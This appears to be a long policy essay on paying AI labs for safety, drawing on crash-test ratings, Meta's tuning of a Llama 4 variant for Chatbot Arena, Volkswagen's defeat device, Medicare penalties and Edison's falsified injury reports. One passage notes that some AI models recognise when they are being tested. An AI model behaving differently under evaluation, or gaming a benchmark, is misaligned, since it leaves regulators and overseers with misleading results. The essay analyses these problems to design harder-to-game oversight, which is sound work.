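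Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, repeated the test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had a good rating on the driver's side. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), only one would have earned a good rating on the passenger side, while three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the worst performer, a 2015 Toyota RAV4, the passenger-side crash pushed the structure up to 13 inches further into the occupant's space than the driver-side crash had, and the door came open.

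Inspectors could not have found the problem by looking. With the bumper covers off, only the RAV4 and a Nissan Rogue looked different on the two sides. Two other models looked symmetrical but still protected the passenger less well, probably because their makers used stronger or slightly thicker material on the driver's side.

Manufacturers weren't cheating when they improved the driver's side first. Every car has a driver but many have no front passenger, and IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. The parts that hold the pedals and steering wheel also make that side slightly stronger to begin with.

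The test still seems to have influenced the design. IIHS also crashed two of the SUVs on the passenger side in an older test, in which 40 percent of the car's width hits the barrier, and found little difference between the sides. Countries that drive on the left already used the older test on the other side of the car, so manufacturers selling worldwide had a reason to strengthen both sides, but only IIHS ran the newer test.

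Once IIHS made clear that passenger-side ratings might be coming, manufacturers began to close the gap. *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (The Truth About Cars, 2017) quotes Mueller saying that many cars had improved passenger airbags that seemed designed for the new test. *10 Cars Pass IIHS' New Passenger-Side Crash Test* reports that 10 of the 13 midsize cars in the first official group earned a good rating. By 2023, nearly every vehicle IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

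The improvements on the driver's side were real. IIHS found that drivers of vehicles rated good were 12 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of those rated poor, after adjusting for vehicle type, weight and driver demographics. The passenger side lagged behind, but there is no evidence that it became more dangerous. This outcome is milder than in Holmstrom and Milgrom's basic model, where unmeasured work disappears.

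A similar gap then appeared in the back seat. IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022) describes 15 small SUVs that all earned a good rating in the older test, which used only a driver dummy. When IIHS added a dummy in the back, two earned a good rating and nine a poor one. In cars from 2007 onwards, belted passengers in the back are 46 percent more likely to be fatally injured than those in front. The back used to be safer, but manufacturers added better belts and airbags mainly to the front.

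### Twenty-seven versions of one model

AI developers have already tuned models for a public ranking. The best-documented case is Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025, which involved Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena. Visitors to the site ask a question and vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. The site uses these votes to score each model.

*Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* explains that the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that reached second place was optimised for conversation and was not the model Meta had released. A few days later, The Decoder (2025) reported that the standard version ranked 32nd. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena as saying that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had used different models for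 different benchmarks and that "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had also tested 27 versions privately on the site in the month before the release. LMArena let a few large developers do this and publish only the score they liked best. Testing many versions raises the best score even if they are all equally good, because some get lucky with the votes. If each score has a typical error of 10 points, the best of 27 identical models will score about 20 points too high on average.

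To test this in practice, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. With so few votes, chance would produce differences of about this size, so a developer gains by choosing the higher score.

A developer can also train on questions from Chatbot Arena. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of this data in a model's final training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The extra data did little to improve its performance on other tasks.

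Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta and had its own models on the site. They also could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they could not tell how much Meta gained from testing 27 of them. The gap between second and 32nd place does not depend on their study and is better evidence that the public ranking was misleading.

Chatbot Arena measures popularity rather than safety, and a high rank earns no government payment, but the case still casts doubt on Arbel's claim that a lab "cannot consistently fake" the achievement needed to top a public leaderboard. Outsiders noticed the substitution within days, which supports the word "consistently", but they could do so because Meta had released the standard model for anyone to test. If a lab submitted a specially cautious version of a closed model for a safety certificate, outsiders would find it harder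 to tell that customers were using a different version.

### Fixed rules are gamed too

Firms can game binding rules too. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Volkswagen cheated to meet a fixed limit and received no bonus for clean cars.

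A safety floor would give fewer firms a reason to cheat than a per-unit reward would, but those firms could have a strong one. Under the floor of 7.5 units in the first section's example, firm B could save about 41 by faking compliance, while a firm already above the floor would gain nothing. With a reward of 8 per unit, either firm could gain 8 from every unit it faked, however safe it already was.

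Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test, but some AI models can already recognise when they are being tested without their developers having intended it. A regulator could therefore get a misleading result even from an honest lab.

### Making the measure harder to game

Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring emissions on ordinary roads, where the software did not detect a test. An AI regulator could similarly test models on questions that labs have not seen, or in conditions that resemble ordinary use.

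A regulator would find it difficult to keep its test questions secret if the model runs on the developer's own computers. Singh and colleagues point out that developers who host their own models can collect every question that Chatbot Arena sends to them. The regulator would have to run the model on its own machines or replace its questions after each round. It could still announce which dangers it would test. IIHS tells manufacturers about new crash tests in advance, and this works because a crash test has no answers to memorise.

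Tests also need to change when firms have learned to pass them. IIHS (2025) stopped testing roof strength in 2022, after manufacturers reinforced their roofs and the government adopted a similar standard. It raised the crash energy in its side-impact test by 82 percent because people were still dying in more severe collisions. It first tested pedestrian-braking systems only in daylight, then added a night test after finding that most of them worked poorly in the dark, when most fatal pedestrian crashes happen. In each case, IIHS used evidence from outside the test to find what the test had missed. A regulator with no information about how AI systems fail in ordinary use would struggle to do the same.

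Random testing can cover more for the same money. In its roof-strength test, IIHS chose the driver's or passenger's side at random, so manufacturers had to reinforce both, according to Mays, an editor at Cars.com. Suppose it costs $10 million to reinforce each side and a good rating is worth $30 million. A manufacturer that reinforces one side passes half the time and gains $5 million on average, while one that reinforces both gains $10 million.

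Random testing works only if the reward is large enough. If the rating were worth $15 million, the manufacturer would reinforce one side for a fixed test but neither side for a random one. If there were ten dangers, each equally expensive to address, and only one were tested at random, the reward would have to exceed the cost of addressing all ten.

Similar arithmetic applies to random audits of spending. With a 25 percent credit, a lab gains 25 cents for each dollar it relabels. If it has a 10 percent chance of being caught, the penalty must be at least $2.50 per relabelled dollar, ten times the gain, to make relabelling not worthwhile. Repaying the credit is far too small a penalty. Annual audits of every frontier lab would help, but only if the auditors could recognise relabelled work.

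A clawback, such as the recapture rule in Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's proposal, can use evidence that appears after payment. Because recapture depends on harm, it also gives labs a reason to work on dangers that no test covers. If a lab has $50 million of past credits at stake and some unmeasured work cuts its chance of a serious failure by one percentage point, the work is worth $500,000 to it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, this raises *β*. The effect is small for rare disasters, though, because cutting the chance by one in 10,000 would be worth only $5,000. A separate clawback for misleading test results would not have to wait for harm, but someone would still have to discover the deception.

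A regulator that pays for several measures leaves less of the work unmeasured. But if it pays for the average score, a lab can concentrate on whichever score is easiest to raise. Suppose a lab can divide 10 units of effort between two areas that are equally easy to improve. If the reward depends on the average, the lab earns as much by putting all 10 units into one area as by putting 5 into each, but if the reward depends on the lower score, it earns the most with an even split. Paying for the lowest score is less attractive when one of the measures is unreliable, since that measure could determine the whole payment.

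Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish the score of every version a developer submits, with no option to withdraw a score, and limit each developer to perhaps three versions at a time. A safety regulator could adopt both rules at little cost. It would also need to check that the model on sale is the one it tested.

Some safety work will remain impossible to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer who can divide tasks between two workers should give one the easily measured tasks and a stronger bonus, and give the other the rest. A government could similarly pay labs for measured safety work and give universities or public institutes fixed grants to look for dangers that nobody can yet test for. Those researchers, like outside testers, would need access to the labs' most advanced models.

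## What similar schemes did in other industries

Hospitals, electric utilities and drug companies have worked under rules that tied part of their revenue to safety or safety research. These schemes are easiest to evaluate when they leave out some firms, or some kinds of harm, that can serve as a comparison.

### Three Medicare schemes

Medicare runs three schemes that tie part of what it pays a hospital to the results of its care.

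| Scheme | What Medicare measures | Most a hospital can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission penalties, since October 2012 | Patients who return to hospital within 30 days | 3 percent of payments (1 percent in the first year) |
| Hospital-acquired condition penalties, since October 2014 | Infections and other harm that patients suffer in hospital | 1 percent |
| Value-based purchasing, since 2013 | Clinical outcomes, safety, patients' experience and efficiency | 2 percent (1 percent in the first year) |

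A hospital that receives $100 million a year from Medicare for inpatient care can lose up to $3 million for readmissions, $1 million for hospital-acquired conditions and $2 million under value-based purchasing. Value-based purchasing also pays bonuses to hospitals that score well.

Readmissions are easy to count because Medicare already receives a bill for each admission. *Reducing Heart Failure Hospital Readmissions* explains that Medicare includes patients who return to a different hospital, and compares each hospital with the national average for similar hospitals.

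*Readmissions performance and penalty experience of safety-net hospitals* found that readmission rates for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia fell after the scheme began. But hospitals across the country faced the penalties at the same time, so this before-and-after comparison cannot separate the penalties' effect from that of other changes. The study also found that safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor patients, reduced readmissions at least as much as other hospitals. Yet a larger share of them paid a penalty in each of the four years studied, because the penalty depends on a hospital's rate rather than its improvement.

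Hospitals could game the measure by keeping a returning patient "under observation", which does not count as an admission even if the patient stays overnight. *The Effect of the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* tested for this by comparing patients who came back just before and just after the 30-day limit. These patients should be nearly identical, but only the earlier ones could cost the hospital money. Overall, the study found no significant difference in how long hospitals kept the two groups under observation. At hospitals that had avoided a penalty, observation stays were about an hour longer for patients who returned within the limit, which may be gaming on a small scale.

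A more serious worry is that the penalties cause deaths, because a hospital reluctant to readmit patients may send home someone who needs treatment. De Lancer Julnes and Choi studied 124,287 records of Medicare patients with heart failure and found that readmissions fell but deaths rose during the penalty phase, according to the review *Hospital value-based payment programs and disparity in the United States*. *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* (Huckfeldt, Escarce and colleagues, 2019) examined deaths in the month after discharge from 3,263 hospitals. Deaths rose among white patients with heart failure, but the trend for pneumonia was stable, and deaths after heart attacks fell more among Black patients than white patients.

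The death rate can also rise without the penalties causing any deaths. Suppose a hospital admits 50 mildly ill patients, of whom 2 percent die, and 50 severely ill patients, of whom 12 percent die, for an overall death rate of 7 percent. If it starts treating 20 of the mildly ill patients at home and nobody's chance of dying changes, the death rate among the 80 patients it still admits rises to 8.25 percent. Researchers adjust for how ill patients are, but hospital records do not capture every difference. Whether the penalties caused any of the extra heart failure deaths is still in dispute.

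The evidence on hospital-acquired conditions is less ambiguous. Gai (2025), in *Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures*, compared infections after colon operations and abdominal hysterectomies, which the scheme covers, with infections after operations it does not cover. If the penalties worked, infections should have fallen more after the covered operations. Gai found no significant difference, though the data ended about a year after the penalties began. According to the review, Hsu and colleagues studied four kinds of infection at 618 hospitals and found no improvement associated with either these penalties or value-based purchasing.

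The design of the penalty may explain part of this. Medicare penalises the quarter of hospitals with the worst scores. If 3,000 hospitals all halved their infections, 750 would still pay. Chance also affects who pays. A hospital that performs 200 colon operations a year with a 3 percent risk of infection should expect six infections, but it could easily record three or nine.

Changes in the scoring method add to the uncertainty. In *Measurement matters*, Vsevolozhskaya, Manz and colleagues (2021) note that early evaluations reported fewer hospital-acquired conditions, while later studies found no clear link between receiving a penalty and the quality of a hospital's care. They suggest that frequent scoring changes, which cost hospitals millions of dollars, may be part of the reason. In *Teaching and Safety-Net Hospital Penalization in the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program*, Serpa,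 Gemeinhardt and colleagues (2024) found that safety-net hospitals with major teaching programmes were twice as likely to pay a penalty as hospitals that were neither safety-net nor major teaching hospitals. These hospitals may provide worse care, but they may also treat sicker patients or look harder for infections.

Value-based purchasing, the broadest of these schemes, also shows little effect. *Measuring the State Dependence Effect in Hospital Payment Adjustment* describes a study by Figueroa and colleagues that compared hospitals in the scheme with 1,348 exempt hospitals. Death rates for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia fell by 0.13 percent at hospitals in the scheme and 0.14 percent at the others. The comparison is imperfect, since many exempt hospitals are small and rural. *Association between degree of exposure to the Hospital Value Based Purchasing Program* suggests comparing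 hospitals that depend heavily on Medicare with those that depend on it less.

Value-based purchasing gives hospitals a small reward for any one improvement because it spreads the money over four areas. If each area counts equally, safety affects about half a percent of a hospital's Medicare inpatient payments. In *Medicare Beneficiaries' Perspectives on the Quality of Hospital Care* (2023), Trenaman, Harrison and Hoch surveyed 1,025 people on Medicare and found that they would weight the areas unequally, with 49 percent for clinical outcomes and 8 percent for efficiency.

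### Electric utilities

Among established forms of regulation, performance-based regulation of utilities comes closest to tying a firm's revenue directly to its performance. A regulator normally sets a utility's prices high enough to cover its costs and give shareholders a certain return on their investment. Under performance-based regulation, part of that return depends on how well the utility does. The regulator chooses a measure, such as the length of power cuts, sets a target, and decides how much the utility will gain or lose by beating or missing it.

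Joskow reports that most American states now use some version of incentive regulation for electricity distribution, but only about a dozen have introduced or are considering a comprehensive scheme. A few regulators told Joskow they avoid the phrase "incentive regulation" because it sounds like a giveaway to utilities.

The sums are usually modest. Illinois law lets the regulator adjust a utility's return by a total of 20 to 60 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), according to *Improving Utility Performance Incentives in the United States* (LeBel, Shipley and colleagues, 2023). In 2022 the regulator approved 32 basis points for ComEd, which serves the Chicago area. If shareholders had $10 billion invested in a utility, 32 basis points would be worth $32 million a year.

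LeBel and colleagues conclude that the results have been mixed or inconclusive, partly because the rewards are small and partly because nobody knows how a utility would have performed without them. A 1991 study found that power plants with such incentives did not run significantly better than others. A 2010 study found that utilities with incentives for better service had shorter power cuts between 1993 and 1999. In Rhode Island, a utility kept exceeding its target for making better use of the grid, which could mean that the incentive worked or that the target was too easy.

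### Edison's injury record

From 1997 to 2003, Southern California Edison's revenue depended directly on its safety record. The California Public Utilities Commission, which sets the company's prices, paid it a reward if its workers suffered fewer injuries than a benchmark and charged a penalty if they suffered more. The initial benchmark was 13 injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked, including minor cases that needed only first aid.

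Edison reported rapid progress and collected $20 million for the first four years. The figures below come from the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Regarding Performance Based Ratemaking (PBR), Finding Violations of PBR Standards* (2008).

| | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-aid cases reported | 511 | 320 | 227 | 174 | 96 | 72 |
| More serious cases reported | 702 | 684 | 586 | 457 | 413 | 299 |

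The total fell by 69 percent in five years, but the table's count of 72 first-aid cases in 2002 looks too low. The commission's investigators cited a rule of thumb of about 300 minor injuries for every 29 serious ones, which would imply roughly 3,100 first-aid cases that year. Edison later found 185 unreported first-aid cases from 2002 at its Mohave facility alone.

Workers kept injuries out of the statistics by treating themselves, seeing their own doctors, or recording time off as holiday. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Edison argues for lower fine*, managers at Edison's San Onofre nuclear plant pressed doctors to close wounds with adhesive strips instead of stitches, because stitches would have made the injury count as more serious.

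The commission's payments were one of several causes. Edison's own investigation found that workers and supervisors cared mainly about a separate company bonus that depended partly on safety. Some groups also shared rewards for going without an injury, so a worker who reported one could cost colleagues money. First-aid records had been incomplete even before the scheme, so the benchmark was unreliable too.

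Edison's customer satisfaction figures were false too. Planners gave the survey company wrong telephone numbers or the numbers of friendly contacts. Meter readers chose which of their customers the company could survey. They did this by pressing a button after a memorable conversation, and nobody could check whether they pressed it after bad ones.

An anonymous letter alerted a senior vice president in March 2003, but Edison's auditors concluded that any problems were inadvertent. Edison hired outside lawyers only after a second letter that November. The commission ended the scheme in 2004. In 2008 it ordered refunds, cancelled rewards and imposed a fine, for a total of $146 million (*CPUC Penalizes Edison $146 Million for Falsifying Data*, 2008).

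Some of the reported fall in injuries may have been real. The commission's investigators wanted it to charge Edison the maximum safety penalty for all seven years, but the commission refused because it considered any estimate of the true injury rate too speculative. It therefore could not tell whether Edison's workers had become safer over the seven years of safety payments.

### A proposal for PG&E

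The commission considered a similar tie for Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), California's largest utility. In November 2018, one of PG&E's power lines started a fire that killed 85 people. The next month, the commission asked whether the company's return should depend on its safety performance, one of many questions about how the company was run that are listed on the commission's *PG&E Safety Culture Investigation* page.

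In June 2019, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Administrative Law Judge's Ruling on Proposals* invited comments on adjusting PG&E's return according to measures of safety. It asked which measures to use, how far the return should move, and whether the company might respond by underreporting problems. In *Travis Kavulla Opening Statement to California Public Utilities Commission on PG&E*, Kavulla, of the R Street Institute think tank, recommended counting deaths, injuries, lost homes and property damage, and warned that measuring safety inputs could turn safety into a checklist.

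The ruling only asked for comments, and the commission appears never to have adopted the tie. It had, however, ordered PG&E in November 2018 to carry out an outside review's safety recommendations. PG&E later said the investigation was still open but that another case had replaced it on some issues. In February 2026, California's wildfire safety regulator, the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, recommended that the state evaluate making part of a utility's revenue depend on safety standards (*SB 254 Resiliency Study Submission to the California Earthquake Authority*, 2026).

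### The wildfire certificate

California adopted a less direct tie. A 2019 law, AB 1054, set up a fund that reimburses the state's three largest utilities after they compensate victims of fires their equipment causes. A utility normally has to repay the fund unless it proves that it acted reasonably. Nossaman's *Landmark Legislation Creates New Wildfire Fund and Overhauls California's Approach* explains that if the utility held a safety certificate when the fire started, the state utilities commission presumes it acted reasonably unless opponents raise serious doubt about its conduct. The certificate may also limit how much the utility repays.

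The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given certified AI developers a presumption in court similar to the one that comes with the wildfire certificate. Either protection is worth most to the firm that expects to cause the most harm.

The Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety's *Certificate (Formerly Safety Certification) FAQ* lists seven conditions a utility must meet to get a certificate, including an approved wildfire plan, evidence that the utility is carrying out the plan, a safety committee on its board, and approved executive pay arrangements. The certificate lasts a year, and the law provides no way to revoke it. The regulator says the certificate does not prove that a utility has taken every possible step to prevent fires, and the state has dropped the word "safety" from the certificate's name.

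The conditions changed how utilities pay their executives only slightly. All three large utilities added safety to the criteria for short-term bonuses, but only PG&E added it to those for long-term bonuses. In 2025, safety determined about 7 to 8 percent of total pay for Edison's executive officers.

The California State Auditor's *Electrical System Safety* (2022) found that the regulator had issued 2020 certificates to all three utilities despite serious deficiencies in their wildfire plans. A court-appointed monitor had reported that PG&E did most of its extra tree-clearing in lower-risk parts of its fire zones and none of its planned enhanced inspections of transmission structures in the highest-risk areas. The regulator mentioned these findings in its letter granting PG&E a certificate, but it could not legally refuse the certificate on the grounds that the company had failed to carry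 out an earlier plan.

The regulator also learned too late whether a utility had kept its promises. Its verdict on one utility's 2020 plan was not due until September 2022, eight months after the utility's 2020 certificate expired.

PG&E's work in 2021 shows how misleading a simple count can be. The company promised to strengthen 180 miles of power lines, with 80 percent of the work in areas that were high-risk, rebuilding after fires, or prone to preventive power cuts. By November it had strengthened 168 miles, close to the promised total, but only 22 percent of those miles were in high-risk areas.

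The regulator's director told the auditor that the certificate was meant to encourage investment in safety, not to punish utilities for the past. CalMatters (2022) quotes her defending the office's reviews as extensive. The auditor recommended that a utility be required to substantially carry out its previous plan before it could get a new certificate. The legislature had not acted on this by October 2022, according to the California State Auditor's *Report 2021-117 Recommendation Responses* (2022).

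AB 1054 also required the utilities to invest $5 billion in safety without earning a return for shareholders, according to the California Wildfire Fund's *Participating utility companies*. The law mandated this spending rather than rewarding it, which removed the utilities' usual incentive to overinvest. Measuring spending was also hard. According to a report carried by Consumer Watchdog, independent auditors could not account for $2.5 billion of the three companies' wildfire spending in 2019 and 2020.

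On January 7, 2025, the Eaton fire broke out near Edison's transmission lines above Altadena, in Los Angeles County. It killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,000 homes and other structures, according to a report carried by ArcaMax. Investigators suspected that the lines started the fire. Edison had spent heavily on making its smaller lines safer but had fallen behind on planned work and inspections for its transmission system.

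Company records showed that some towers on the lines under investigation were an "ignition risk" and long overdue for repair (*Power lines near the Eaton fire needed "ignition risk" repairs, records show*, Los Angeles Times, 2025). According to an opinion article in Pasadena Now by the author of AB 1054, Edison received its latest certificate less than a month before the fire, when 94 work orders were open on towers near where it started. Edison denies that its transmission line maintenance suffered before the fire.

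Edison planned to use the state wildfire fund to cover costs from the Eaton Fire (von Kaenel, 2025, *Southern California Edison to tap state wildfire fund for Eaton Fire costs*). Because the company had a certificate, the commission will presume that it acted reasonably unless someone casts serious doubt on its conduct. The regulator has since given Edison a new certificate, as it announced in *Energy Safety Issues Certificates to PG&E, SCE, SDG&E, and BVES*.

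One fire does not prove that the certificate failed, because there might have been more fires without it. All the large utilities have certificates, so there is no obvious group to compare them with. Fire statistics are also hard to interpret. In the areas that the state fire agency covers, electrical power started 297 fires in 2018 and 335 in 2020, but the area burned fell from 247,000 acres to 59,000. Whether a bonus was higher in 2018 or 2020 would have depended on whether it was based on the number of fires or the acres burned. Wind and drought can also easily outweigh anything a utility does in a single year.

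Joseph's *Case study* (2023), which examines California's wildfire rules for lessons about AI, identifies another weakness. A regulator may be reluctant to refuse a utility a certificate because doing so could damage the utility's finances and raise its customers' bills. Governments and businesses that come to depend on an AI developer could face the same problem. Experts interviewed for the study thought court liability had influenced utilities much more than official penalties had. San Diego Gas & Electric, for example, improved its fire prevention after residents sued it over a 2007 fire, and its voluntary practices later influenced the rules for all the large utilities.

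### Testing medicines in children

Drug companies used to test few of their products in children, so doctors often had to guess the right dose. In 1997 Congress offered companies six extra months without generic competition if they completed studies in children that the FDA requested. A company can earn the extension even if the studies don't show that the drug works in children. *Regulation (EC) No 1901/2006 on medicinal products for paediatric use* later introduced a similar reward in the European Union, which also depends on conducting the studies and not on their results.

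Between 1998 and May 2008, companies carried out more than 300 studies under the American scheme, and these led to 148 changes in drug labels, according to *Recent developments and strategies in pediatric pharmacology research in the USA*. About half the studies tested whether a drug worked, a third examined how children's bodies processed it, and a fifth evaluated safety. *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs* reports that 254 drugs earned the extra six months between 2002 and 2023.

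This comparison over time has no control group, but the effect is hard to dismiss. Companies had done little research on children until the late 1990s, and the reward depended on studies that the FDA had specifically requested. Label changes give doctors information they lacked, though they do not show how many children avoided harm. The FDA also used data from the companies' trials of antidepressants and stimulants in its later analyses.

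The reward depends far more on a drug's sales than on the cost of the studies. Suppose two companies each spend $15 million on trials and keep 80 cents of each dollar of sales during the extra six months of protection from generics. A drug with sales of $2 billion a year brings in $800 million over those six months. A drug with sales of $10 million a year brings in $4 million, so its maker loses $11 million by doing the trials. According to *Pharmaceutical research in paediatric populations and the new EU Paediatric Legislation*, Li and colleagues (2007) found that returns varied widely in practice, could be negative for some drugs, and overcompensated the makers of the best-selling ones.

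Drug companies have the strongest reason to run children's studies of drugs that already sell well, mostly to adults, rather than of the drugs children need most. The orphan drug tax credit also had the least effect where potential sales were low.

Buyers bear the cost because they wait longer for cheap generics. A six-month extension for three classes of drugs cost Utah's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes, $2.2 million over 18 months, according to *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines?*. The researchers projected a national cost of $430 million. *Estimating Costs of Market Exclusivity Extensions For 4 Top-Selling Prescription Drugs* (Hong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) estimated that delays of 7 to 13 months in generic competition for four drugs cost $3.5 billion over two years. That study covered exclusivity extensions in general, not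 only those for testing in children.

### Which of these conditions AI meets

The clearest gains came from paying a large reward for a narrow task that officials could check.

| Scheme | Narrow, checkable task | Frequent outcomes | Size of reward or penalty | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing drugs in children | Yes | Not needed | Very large for popular drugs | Many more studies |
| Readmission penalties | Yes | Yes | Up to 3% of payments | Fewer readmissions, but disputed effect on deaths |
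| Hospital-acquired condition penalties | Partly | Often too few at one hospital | 1% of payments | None in the controlled studies |
| Value-based purchasing | No | Mostly | Up to 2% of payments | No clear effect on deaths |
| Edison's injury scheme | No, because Edison supplied the data | Yes | About $5 million a year | Unknown |
| Wildfire certificate | Partly | No | Potentially very large, but only after a fire | Unknown |

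Six schemes are too few to show how much each feature mattered. A large reward might even have made Edison's reporting worse, since the company would have gained more from each unreported injury.

A government could pay frontier AI labs for some narrow tasks, such as human uplift trials, in the way the FDA pays for children's studies. A regulator could specify a trial in advance and pay for its completion whatever the result, so that the lab would have no financial reason to hide bad news. Paying, say, twice the cost of the trial instead of a share of sales would avoid overpaying the largest developers. But a trial would make a model safer only if someone acted on the findings, just as a new drug label helps patients only if doctors act on it.

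Like hospital readmissions, everyday AI failures happen often enough to compare firms by them. But Medicare could count readmissions from its own bills, while AI developers hold the logs of their models' conversations, as Edison held its injury records. A regulator that relied on developers to report their own failures would repeat Edison's scheme unless outsiders could inspect the logs.

Catastrophic AI risks are more like wildfires, but wildfires happen often enough for regulators to learn from them. California knew which power lines needed repair and which areas were most likely to burn, and it still certified utilities that neglected them. AI regulators have less reliable knowledge of which precautions matter most.

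AI firms' sales are so high that a government could easily make the reward large, but it would have more trouble finding out whether the reward worked. Medicare's researchers could study thousands of hospitals. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and any national scheme would probably cover all of them at once. Gai's method could get around this by comparing harms that a scheme covers with similar harms that it does not. If a government paid AI firms to reduce some kinds of failure but not others, researchers could check whether the rewarded kinds fell faster and whether the rest got worse.

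## Effects on competition, cost and the AI race

Even if a government could see that a reward was making AI firms safer, it would still have to ask how much the improvement cost. Paying firms based on what they spend tends to be expensive, for reasons economists first worked out by studying utilities.

### Paying firms to spend

In 1962 the economists Averch and Johnson showed that a utility will use too much capital, such as power plants and lines, if its regulator permits a set return on capital that is higher than the cost of raising the money. This is now called the Averch–Johnson effect.

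Suppose a utility pays investors 7 percent a year for capital, and the regulator lets it earn 10 percent a year on the capital it invests. The utility can do a job by hiring staff for $8 million a year or by buying equipment for $130 million. The equipment costs more, because the capital for it costs $9.1 million a year even if the equipment never wears out. But the utility may earn $13 million a year on the equipment, which leaves shareholders $3.9 million. If it hires staff instead, it recovers only their wages from customers, and shareholders gain nothing.

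In the standard model, the utility keeps buying capital until the last dollar's worth brings in only

*r − λ(s − r) / (1 − λ)*,

where *r* is the cost of capital, *s* is the permitted return, and *λ*, between 0 and 1, shows how tightly the limit binds. An unregulated firm would stop at *r*. The utility therefore behaves as if capital were cheaper than it is.

Paying an AI firm according to how much it spends on safety has a milder version of this effect. Under a 25 percent credit, a lab still bears 75 cents of every dollar, so it loses money on work that achieves nothing. But the credit can lead it to choose a more expensive way to prevent a failure. Suppose the lab can prevent one either with $100 million of qualifying research or by dropping a risky feature, which would cost it $80 million in profit. The credit lowers the lab's cost for the research to $75 million, so the lab does the research,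 and preventing the failure costs $20 million more in total than it had to.

Delaying a release, narrowing it or abandoning a product may be some of the most effective precautions a lab can take, but they do not count as research spending on a tax return.

Padding safety spending just to collect the reward pays only if a firm gets back more than it spends, as it would under a contract that covered its costs plus 10 percent. To prevent this, a government that added a safety credit to other tax benefits would have to keep their combined value below what the firm spends.

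### The insurers' spending rule

A government could instead require labs to spend a minimum share of their revenue on safety. The United States has had a rule like this for health insurers since 2011. Insurers must spend at least 80 percent of premiums on medical claims in the individual and small-employer markets, and 85 percent in the large-employer market. An insurer that falls short has to refund the difference to its customers. Congress meant the rule to lower premiums.

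If an insurer collects $100 and spends $79 on claims, it owes its customers $1. It would keep the same amount if claims rose by a dollar, so it gains nothing by keeping them down. The rule limits its profit margin but not its total profit, so its incentives resemble those of Averch and Johnson's utility.

Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2019), in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance*, compared insurers that had usually been below the minimum with insurers that had already met it. Both had followed steady trends for years before the rule took effect. In a 2018 draft, they estimated that claims then rose by 7 percent at the low-spending insurers in the individual market, almost exactly enough to reach the minimum. The estimate for the group market was 2 percent, but imprecise. Premiums barely changed.

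Insurers may have reported some administrative spending as medical claims, since their administrative spending seems to have fallen. But the fall was small compared with the rise in claims, so relabelling explains little of that rise.

The comparison cannot show whether the rule also changed insurers that had already complied. Marone told the American Economic Association that some of the extra spending had probably reduced what patients paid themselves. But if hospitals and doctors simply charged more, the extra money didn't buy any more care. The economist Zhao lists several other studies that link the rule to higher medical costs, and some that link it to better finances for insurers.

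The agency that runs the scheme cites the refunds and the higher share spent on care as evidence of success. Cicala and colleagues point out that the agency's estimate of customers' savings takes today's claims costs as given, although the rule itself may have raised them. A government that judged an AI rule by labs' rising safety budgets could make the same mistake.

Suppose a lab with $60 billion in annual revenue has to spend 3 percent of it, or $1.8 billion, on safety. If its engineers learn to run the same tests for $300 million less, the lab must spend the $300 million on something else that counts as safety. Some of that might pay for useful research, and some might only raise the salaries of the few people who can do it. Under a 25 percent credit with no minimum, the lab would keep $225 million of the saving, so it would have a strong reason to look for cheaper methods.

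### Large firms and newcomers

Certification favours large firms if its cost does not depend on a firm's size. Suppose it costs $20 million a year and, before that cost, raises a firm's annual profit by 4 percent of its sales. A firm with $10 billion in sales would gain $380 million a year, while one with $100 million in sales would lose $16 million and so would stay uncertified. Firms would break even at $500 million in sales.

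The small firm also loses profit when its rivals earn the reward. Tsoy gives a standard formula for the profits of competing firms. Suppose two such firms have unit costs equal to half the highest price any customer would pay, and a reward cuts one firm's costs by 10 percent. If their products are close substitutes (a substitutability parameter of 0.8), that firm's profit rises by 36 percent and its rival's falls by 13 percent. If the products are quite different (a parameter of 0.2), the first firm's profit rises by 23 percent and its rival's falls by 2 percent. A reward for certified firms therefore reduces uncertified firms' profits most where products are most alike.

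A government could pay for small firms' audits or charge fees in proportion to sales. It could also pay the reward as a fixed sum instead of per token, which would give certified firms no extra reason to cut prices.

One advantage small firms have is that fewer people are watching them. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models a newcomer trying to match an established company's performance. Each company trains a simple statistical model and decides how much of its data to label with the best-performing answers and how much with the safest ones. Using more of the safest answers makes the model safer but worse at its main job. The established company has to be safer to protect its reputation, so the newcomer can match its performance with less data.

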